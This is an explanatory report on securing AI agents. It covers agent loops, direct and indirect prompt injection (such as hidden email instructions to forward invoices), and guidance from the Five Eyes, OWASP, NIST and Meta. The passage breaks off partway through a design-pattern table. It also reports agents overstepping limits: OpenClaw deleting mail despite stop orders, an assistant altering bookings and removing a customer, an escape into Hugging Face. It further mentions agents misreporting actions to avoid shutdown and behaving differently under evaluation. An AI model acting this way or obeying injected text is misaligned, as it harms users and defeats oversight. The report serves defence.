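# Security practices for AI agents, and why deployers often ignore them

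## How AI agents act, and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools connected to it. On its own, a language model only produces text. Once someone connects it to a mail account, a command line or a payment service, it can write commands that send a message, delete a file or spend money.

Governments, standards bodies and the companies that build agents have published a lot of advice on running them safely, but the people who run them often don't follow it. When an agent does damage, it matters whether the people running it knew of a security control and skipped it, knew of one but found it too costly or unworkable, or had no published control to use. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how agents work and a few terms from computer security. This section explains most of this with one invented example,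 an agent that manages the mailbox of a clerk who handles a small company's invoices.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the clerk types a request to answer any supplier who is asking about a late payment. The software around the model, the harness, does nearly everything that follows. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mailbox agent would run in much the same way:

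1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive: the product's built-in instructions, descriptions of the tools (search, read, send, delete), any rules the clerk has set, and her request.
2. The model takes in this text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for software outside the model to do something. Here it requests a search of the inbox for the word "overdue".
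3. The harness runs the search.
4. The harness adds the results to the context and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats, with requests to read one message and then to send a reply, until the model produces an ordinary message for the clerk instead of another tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness sends every email that leaves the clerk's account, so between steps 2 and 3, ordinary software can inspect a request and refuse it.

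The context also has a maximum length. Codex resends the conversation so far with each new request, so a long job can fill the context. When the text passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The model loses anything the shorter version omits.

### Why an email can give orders

At step 4, a supplier's email enters the same context as the clerk's request. The harness can label the parts. Codex gives each item in its opening prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and Bolin says the role indicates how much weight the content should have. But before the model runs, the prompt becomes a single sequence of tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text. A label can make the model less likely to follow an instruction in an email, but it cannot rule out that the model will follow it.

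Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the agent directly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example. An insider asks an agent that installs security patches to do its usual work and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group.

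In indirect injection, an attacker with no access to the agent plants instructions in something the agent will read. The clerk might receive a query about an invoice that also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. She sees only the query, but the model also receives the hidden instruction.

This form is more worrying for a mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The paper also points out that tools make attacks more serious, because the same attack that gets misleading text out of a chatbot can get an agent to run code or send data away. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections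 Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 7 October 2026) reported that the security vendor Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. The discovery of these emails doesn't show how often assistants obey them.

SQL injection is an older attack that works in a similar way. Software uses the language SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written website builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the surname field can then add a command, which the database will run. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname.

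*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues against expecting the kind of fix that worked for SQL injection. David C, an NCSC technical director, writes that the SQL fix works because a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Researchers try to detect injected text, train models to put the real instructions first, or mark which passages are data. He regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, though they can make an attack harder. Filters that block known phrases do less, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

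This argument is based on how current models work and isn't a proof. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, though a different kind of model might change that. Whether a cure is impossible or just hasn't been found, anyone setting up an agent now has to plan for some attacks getting through.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

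David C prefers to compare the agent to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The sender of the planted email cannot open the clerk's mailbox, but the agent can, so the sender works through the agent. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that the sensible course is to reduce how often it is confused and how much damage this does. To estimate the damage, he suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly. For the clerk's company, that means a stranger could read, send and delete her mail.

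Least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its present task needs, shrinks that worst case. To answer suppliers, the agent has to read the clerk's inbox and send replies, but it doesn't need the delete tool or access to anyone else's mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate counts an email assistant with write access to any inbox among its examples of overly broad permissions. David C relays a stricter rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot send mail as the clerk, so under this rule an agent reading a stranger's mail couldn't either. Taken literally, the rule would stop the mailbox agent from replying to suppliers by itself, and designers have looked for less restrictive arrangements.

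Access also tends to outlast the reason for it. Perhaps the clerk switched on deletion in March to clear out old newsletters and forgot about it. That left a standing permission, which she granted once and no software checks at each action, and an attacker can exploit it with an email planted in October. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same fault in software that checks an agent's entitlements only at start-up and keeps acting on an outdated "allow". Sometimes a user can grant a standing permission with one click. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approving a shell command with the "don't ask again" option saves a rule that, according to Anthropic, usually covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

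An allow list names the systems, tools and actions that an agent may use, and the software refuses everything else. If the clerk's agent may send mail only to forty known suppliers, the software blocks the message to the forwarding address in the planted email because that address is not on the list. Lists of forbidden actions are easier to get around, since there is usually another way to write the same action. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared store. The rule misses the same upload written as `git -C . push`. Allow lists also need upkeep, because an outdated one may give an agent access that nobody still intends it to have.

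A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. If the mailbox agent has to run a small program to open an odd attachment, the harness can run the program in a sandbox that contains only that file and has no internet connection. This sandbox does not restrict the send tool, which runs outside it and works through the mail provider's servers. Real products have this gap too. The Codex sandbox covers only the product's own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other sources have to enforce their own guardrails. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the operating-system sandbox governs shell commands but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which needs separate permission rules.

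Human approval is a rule that a person must confirm an action before the agent carries it out. The harness shows the clerk the recipient and the text, and waits for her to confirm. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish boundaries ("What can it touch?") from approvals ("When must it ask?") and recommend deciding on each deliberately. Approval can catch mistakes that no list would, such as a wrong attachment on a message to the right supplier, but only if the clerk reads what she is shown, and she may no longer do so by the fortieth confirmation of the day.

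The company can check whether all this works by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Before the agent goes live, a tester might send it two hundred emails with planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Even a low rate is not fully reassuring here, because an attacker can send more emails at almost no cost.

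### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

Suppose the clerk wants to be sure that the agent deletes nothing. She can write "never delete anything" in its instructions, or her company can give the agent access that doesn't include deletion. The instruction is an instructed limit, which is in the context with everything else and works to the extent that the model follows it. The restricted access is an enforced limit, which software outside the model applies whatever the model produces. Anthropic explicitly makes this distinction for Claude Code, where instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

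Both kinds can exist for the same rule. Codex's sandbox blocks certain commands, and Codex also describes the sandbox in the prompt, which presumably saves the model from wasting effort on commands that will fail.

Instructed limits are useful because they can express things that software cannot easily check, such as "be careful with the supplier we are in dispute with". Enforced limits are crude, so an agent with permission to email suppliers can still email them nonsense. Relying on an instruction becomes a problem when the action it is meant to prevent is irreversible.

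In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people command through chat apps, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting mail in bulk, according to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. She sent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, and the agent carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on. The same routine had worked on a small test inbox. She thought, but was not certain, that the real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the context, shortening it and losing her instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that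 she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something.

Either way, only written instructions protected her mail from the agent. Hiding the delete button would have done little to enforce a limit, because a screenshot shows the agent operating the mailbox through typed commands. Read-only credentials would have prevented deletion, with or without the lost sentence.

### Harm with no attacker

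Agents can do damage while carrying out an ordinary request, without being attacked, and even a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't prevent this. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Directorate treats this as specification gaming, where a system achieves the literal objective in a way its user didn't intend.

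*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that develops more slowly, over several steps. In its demonstration, a user asked for a basic security check, and the agent moved from inspection to changing the firewall to restarting services, until the machine was inaccessible. Each step was defensible given the one before it. A filter for hostile text would have found none. Least privilege and human approval would still have helped, since neither depends on why the agent is about to do something harmful.

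### Who decides what

The company that trains the model influences how strongly it favours the clerk's instructions over a sentence in an email. The maker of the agent product writes the harness, and so decides which tools exist, which settings start switched on and whether there is an approval step. The decision about approval can be made early and almost by default. For example, Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* offers programmers a ready-made loop that runs tool calls automatically, and directs those who want human approval to write the loop by hand. "Developer" covers both roles, and one company often fills both, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

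The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and decides what it can access. The deployer may be the clerk herself or her employer, and the two can have different powers. For example, the University of Vermont explains that when administrators centrally deny Claude Code access to a path, individual users cannot restore it.

Anthropic's *How we approach security* assigns much of the responsibility to the deployer. Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants, and the user is responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. This accurately describes who gives permission, but deployers can choose only among options that someone else built. If the mailbox product has no setting that requires confirmation before sending, the clerk cannot turn one on, and no deployer can fix the model's vulnerability to injected text. The Australian Signals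 Directorate and its partners divide their recommendations accordingly, addressing those on design mainly to developers and those on deployment and operation mainly to vendors and the organisations that run the agents.

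## What government agencies and OWASP recommend

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide for organisations that build, sell or run AI agents. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the agencies' five countries. The guide is useful for judging later failures because it shows which controls deployers could have read about by May 2026.

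The agencies regard agents as IT systems that run on ordinary software and networks, rather than as a wholly new security problem, and want organisations to manage them under their existing security frameworks. An appendix lists 18 measures to put in place before adopting any agent, such as replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job ends. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than handing it to an agent.

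### Five categories of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. They name two specific risks under privilege, four under behaviour, six under structure and three under accountability. They cover the remaining category, design and configuration, in a single paragraph without subdividing it.

Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. An agent may have more access than its job requires, or an attacker may steal its credentials and impersonate it. Theft is easier when an organisation never changes an agent's credentials, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly.

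Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make while setting up the system. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent looks up account information, and the organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can reach account functions that should require a fresh check for every request. The agent is also poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them next.

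Behaviour risks come from how an agent uses its legitimate access. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates require reboots. The agencies include prompt injection and deception in this category. An agent might, for example, deceive its operators by misreporting its actions to avoid being shut down.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent's invented answer can become another agent's input. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can exploit this by writing a persuasive description for a malicious tool, or can give the tool a name similar to a legitimate one's.

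Accountability risks appear when someone tries to find out what happened. Suppose one agent plans a payment, a second retrieves the records, and a third executes the payment, which turns out to be wrong. Each agent's log covers only part of the decision, and the logs may be long and repetitive.

Real incidents would often fall into several categories. For example, the agencies list their procurement scenario under privilege, but it also involves misplaced trust between agents and a misleading log.

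### Advice at four stages

The practices follow the life of an agent, from design to daily operation. The guide's word for the organisation running the agent is "operator", which here means the deployer. Counting the bulleted practices gives these totals:

| Stage | Main readers | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted registry |
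| Development | Developers and vendors | 34 | Test agents in a sandbox; keep a way to return to an earlier version; limit tools to an approved list |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | 23 | Increase access in phases; make the agent stop and ask a person in uncertain situations |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | 37 | Monitor tool calls; require human approval for high-impact actions; check authorisation at every request |

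That makes 108 recommendations. A further 14, on future risks, are for researchers and security practitioners and cover improving threat information, evaluations and methods of analysis. Some of the 108 repeat the same measure. Least privilege, for example, appears once under design and twice under operation, and advice to avoid persuasive tool descriptions appears at two stages.

Fourteen of the 37 operating practices concern monitoring and auditing. Some are routine, such as keeping full logs, but others go beyond what most monitoring systems do, such as comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts.

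### How the procurement agent fails

In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspond with vendors. The agencies don't match controls to the individual steps, but their lists contain at least one that bears on each:

1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. The agencies recommend minimum permissions and separate agents for separate functions. One agent could read contracts and another could prepare payments, and neither would need to edit a contract.

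2. The organisation evaluates the permissions only once, at deployment. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that checks identity and authorisation for each request. They also want just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, so that the agent receives the access only when it needs it.

3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. Authenticating messages between agents would not solve this, because the messages really do come from the procurement agent. It would help more to check critical facts against several sources and to put strict controls on handoffs.

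4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The agencies recommend an allow list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. This could stop an altered version from running, but verification can miss things, so they also recommend checking the tool's responses for malicious instructions.

5. The attacker uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments, without setting off an alert. Mandatory human approval would interrupt this. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as approval by a person.

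6. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its work, which delays detection. Denying agents write access to logs, another recommended practice, wouldn't help here because nobody has altered the log. A record of which tools the agent used and what they returned would give an investigator something to trace.

The controls at steps 1 and 5 would probably matter most. If the agent cannot edit contracts, the attacker cannot edit them through it, whichever tool he has compromised. Payments are harder to protect this way because handling them is part of the agent's job. A person would have to confirm them, or software would have to restrict the amounts and recipients.

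Cryptography helps less here than its prominence in the guide might suggest. Several operating practices require signatures or fresh proofs of identity before an agent acts. These checks would stop an impostor, but in this scenario the real agent uses valid credentials to make the request on the attacker's behalf.

The organisation in the scenario granted broad access to make the work easier. The best controls would bring back some of the inconvenience, so a deployer could fully understand the danger and still grant the same access.

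### Low-risk tasks, only or at first

The guide's strictest advice would have ruled out the procurement agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and approving payments is neither. They also advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

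Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. An agent managing the invoice clerk's mailbox, for example, could draft replies for her to send and archive messages instead of deleting them. She would save less time, but most of the agent's mistakes would be easy to undo.

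The case for this caution is the same as for least privilege: it limits the damage even when an injected instruction gets through.

The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no threshold for what counts as low-risk. An agent with a routine task can still have dangerous access. For example, an agent that answers suppliers may have access to bank details and password-reset links in the clerk's mailbox.

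The rule is also somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the guide. The agencies first note that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure, defence and mission-critical work. They then give advice on isolating high-risk agents and approving high-stakes actions, which an organisation following the rule would seldom need. They conclude by recommending that organisations start with low-risk tasks and expand incrementally, which is less strict than limiting agents to such tasks.

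The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave the weaker version of this advice in a July statement, after OpenAI's models escaped their environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. The Directorate advised starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Under this advice, the clerk's company could eventually let the agent send mail or handle payments if it had good reason to trust the agent.

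### The problem of validation

It is not clear where those grounds would come from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that current evaluations capture only part of real conditions, and that their results can change with small differences in wording and vary between scenarios. They write that these limitations make reliable validation of agent security and system architectures "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation.

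This undercuts one of their own recommendations, which is to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. Evaluation is more useful for deciding when to reduce it. If the clerk's agent forwards invoices to a stranger in a test, the company has a good reason to withdraw the agent's access to the send tool. But even if the agent passes two hundred tests, a differently worded email might still trick it into forwarding invoices.

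Enforced limits are easier to test. A tester can check whether read-only credentials allow deletion without having to predict how the model will respond to a particular email. The result holds however the model behaves, though it doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

The agencies admit to other limits. Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and their tools may act where the organisation has no monitoring. Security tools for agents have gaps, and the relevant standards are immature. The agencies also warn that existing threat frameworks concentrate on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

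### How usable the guide is

The guide's recommendations are not binding. In the disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general and tell readers not to rely on it in any particular circumstance. They accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

The guide doesn't rank its 108 practices or offer a minimum set for a company with one agent and no security staff, so a small business could read all of it and still not know what to do first. It also doesn't estimate what any of the practices would cost. It addresses cost only indirectly, for example by recommending efficient ways to store logs that would otherwise become very large.

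The Directorate's July statement makes eight recommendations, covering minimum permissions, human approval, monitoring, logging, testing, checks on third-party tools, gradual deployment and isolation. It is addressed to small and medium businesses as well as to large organisations and government, but "continuously monitoring agent behaviour" is a substantial job for a small company.

The practices also differ in maturity, though the guide presents them all in the same form. For identity and access, *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps separate the mature practices from the rest. Organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials using established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one piece of software act for a user with limited access. Work on carrying those limits through a chain of agents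 is still under way. Efforts to bind a consumer agent's credentials to its user's identity are at an early stage.

Least privilege, network separation, backups and rollback are all older than AI agents. Other practices are much less settled, such as scoring an agent's trustworthiness, monitoring for "goal drift", and using interpretability tools, which analyze what happens inside a model, to explain an agent's decisions. The guide sets no standard for how accurate those explanations must be.

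This difference affects how much blame a deployer deserves when something goes wrong. A deployer who leaves delete permission on for an agent that only needs to read has skipped a familiar control. It would be harder to blame a deployer for lacking a reliable goal-drift monitor, because none may have been available.

### OWASP's ten risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes software security advice, had already released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and the review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The Five Eyes agencies include the Top 10 among their further resources.

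Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the entries and attached named incidents to six of them:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant |
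| ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent misuses or leaks credentials, or exceeds its intended access | None |
| ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool or other component is compromised | An exploit involving GitHub's tool connection for agents |
| ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution | Text leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT, an open-source agent |
| ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning | False material stored earlier changes later behaviour | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
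| ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08: Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected systems | None |
| ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | None |
| ASI10: Rogue Agents | An agent conceals its actions or acts on its own account | Replit, a coding platform |

Most of this overlaps with the agencies' guide, although accountability has no entry of its own. OWASP also adds the principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege determines whether the clerk's agent can send mail, while least agency also covers whether it may decide to do so by itself.

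#### ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse

An agent must prove to a mail server or payment service that it is authorised to use it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises OWASP's ASI03 risk as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials and access. The easiest ways of giving an agent access make these failures likely.

Suppose the clerk gives the agent her password. The mail server then treats them as the same user, so the agent can do whatever she can, and the log records its actions as hers. Running the agent under her account on her own computer creates much the same problem. NIST points out that this makes it hard to establish later who was responsible for a transaction.

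A programmer might instead use an API key, a string that software presents to gain access to a service. The key doesn't prove who is presenting it, and it often gives access to the whole service. NIST reports that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If an attacker's email gets the agent to reveal a file containing the key, the attacker can use the service directly.

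A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity, linked to the clerk's, and a short-lived token that permits only certain actions. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also ties the token to a cryptographic key. Whoever presents the token must prove they hold the key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

Good credentials make theft harder and show who acted, but they don't solve the confused deputy problem, in which an agent is tricked into misusing its legitimate access. A separate control has to check whether the agent should send a particular message.

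#### ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation

Human approval is the usual candidate for that control, but it can fail. In ASI09, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe how confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions.

For example, an attacker emails the clerk a forged invoice with new bank details. The agent prepares a payment and reports that the details match the supplier's latest invoice, which is true because the forged invoice is the latest one. The clerk finds the explanation sensible and approves the payment. The approval step worked as designed, but she relied on the agent for the facts she needed to check its work.

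Approval also fails when an agent asks so often that its user stops reading the requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password floods the account's owner with login requests until the owner accepts one.

Reviewers would tire less if they received fewer approval requests. The Five Eyes agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, with particular attention to costly or irreversible ones. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as another way to reduce interruptions.

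Neither measure would help much with the forged invoice, because the clerk needs information from a source other than the agent, such as the supplier's existing bank details in the finance system. The agencies' advice to check critical facts against several sources would help more than another approval box.

Some agent software lets the agent ask its user for more information during a task, which is useful when a request is ambiguous. NIST warns that the agent can also ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user. That would reintroduce the credential sharing described under ASI03.

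#### OWASP's later work

In early December 2026, the project's download page still offered its original agentic list (OWASP, 2025). On 2 September, however, OWASP (2026) had announced a revision of its separate list for applications built on language models, along with a new Agent Control Standard. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reported that "excessive agency" had moved from sixth place to third in that revision.

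The higher ranking is weak evidence that such incidents have become more common, and stronger evidence that specialists worry about them more. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Top 10 für LLM-Anwendungen 2026*, a vote among experts determined three quarters of the ranking and incident data determined the rest. The project collected 7,714 incidents and classified 6,639 of them by machine.

OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* in November. The guide is for people building and defending agents, and covers identity, supply chains, testing and protection while an agent is running. OWASP has also published a roundup of incidents from the third quarter of the year. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, OWASP concluded in the roundup that prompt restrictions alone cannot reliably contain an agent. It recommended stronger network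 isolation, narrower credentials, monitoring and control over who can publish software. The first three are also in the May guide, which covers software publishing only by implication, as one more permission to restrict.

### NIST's agent standards

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, is a longer-term project to help produce the standards that the Five Eyes agencies found immature. It consists of voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, work on open protocols that let agents communicate, and research into security and identity. NIST started by requesting information about agent security and planning listening sessions for particular sectors.

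NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on 5 February 2026. It consists mostly of questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information is essential for identifying an AI agent. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

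*Back to the Future* drew on those responses, and its main message was that early deployments are repeating old mistakes with passwords, keys and access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a research organisation. According to Biometric Update, the principles require an agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

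The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. To deal with a confused deputy, NIST combines limited delegation and least privilege with access rules that always produce the same result for the same request. These rules are enforced, so a persuasive email shouldn't be able to change them.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A deployer can adopt parts of the design now, but may not be able to buy a product that provides all of it.

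Two other publications from the autumn are relevant, though neither is a general guide to running agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that these are mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers. They cover access by automated services as well as people, and address signing keys, token lifetimes, revocation and how to prevent the reuse of stolen tokens. The guidelines are not specifically about agents, but an organisation could apply them to the credentials described under ASI03.

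In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices are for developers of the most advanced models and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One recommended step is to confirm containment before letting agents resume work.

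Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices do have a narrow scope, covering agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. They may not cover an agent that obeys a planted email, because that agent has received an instruction. They are also not written mainly for companies whose systems someone else's agent has broken into.

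NIST has not yet published the most practical part of its work for ordinary deployers. The NCCoE plans to test its identity principles in business and consumer settings using commercial products, then publish a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them.

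## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Since some prompt injections will get through, researchers and companies have published designs that try to limit the damage. The simplest are rules about which abilities a deployer should never combine in one agent. The most elaborate, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, rebuilds the agent so that the text of an email cannot determine which action the agent takes next. These designs work best when someone can describe the job exactly in advance, but people often want agents for jobs they can't describe that way.

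### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", published a rule that needs no security training to apply. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model
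- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

An attacker can easily trick an agent into sending him private data if the agent can access that data, read content from untrusted sources, and send messages to outsiders. An invoice clerk's mailbox agent can do all three from its first day. Her mailbox contains invoices and password-reset links, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail.

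Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft. Few deployers want to give up the private data, since they usually connected the tools to work with it. The outgoing route is harder to close than it looks because it takes many forms. For example, an agent can put stolen data in the web address of an image it loads or of a link it shows the user to click.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. These fixes protect only the combinations of tools that a vendor has built itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and then only the user can check the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough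 to make the theft possible. GitHub's MCP server could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's rule is about stolen data. It doesn't cover an attacker who wants the agent to delete the clerk's mail or pay a false invoice, because no data has to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the rule to these cases. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta wants agents to have "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

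- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance.

If a job needs all three properties and the agent can't split it by starting a new session with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research something on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems.

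Meta's main example, Email-Bot, is much like the clerk's agent, and Meta gives three ways to make it comply. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The third would suit the clerk best, because her allow list of forty suppliers would let routine replies go out without her approval. If she restricted the senders instead, an attacker who took over a supplier's account would count as trusted.

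Meta's original diagram labelled it "safe" for an agent to both process untrusted input and change state. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that such an agent can do harm even without access to private or sensitive systems, and that adding an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta has since revised the diagram. In the text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of injection.

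Meta also warns that the rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that reads only its user's own drafts satisfies the rule but could still delete them all. The rule would have helped Summer Yue, even though no attacker was involved when OpenClaw deleted her mail. Her agent had all three properties, so the rule called for supervision, and an approval step enforced by software would have stopped the deletions.

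### Six patterns for safer agents

Both rules restrict what an agent can reach and mostly leave its internal design unchanged. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns for that internal design. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

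| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | A customer-service agent returns a link to the customer's last order |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The agent reads today's calendar and emails the schedule to a named manager |
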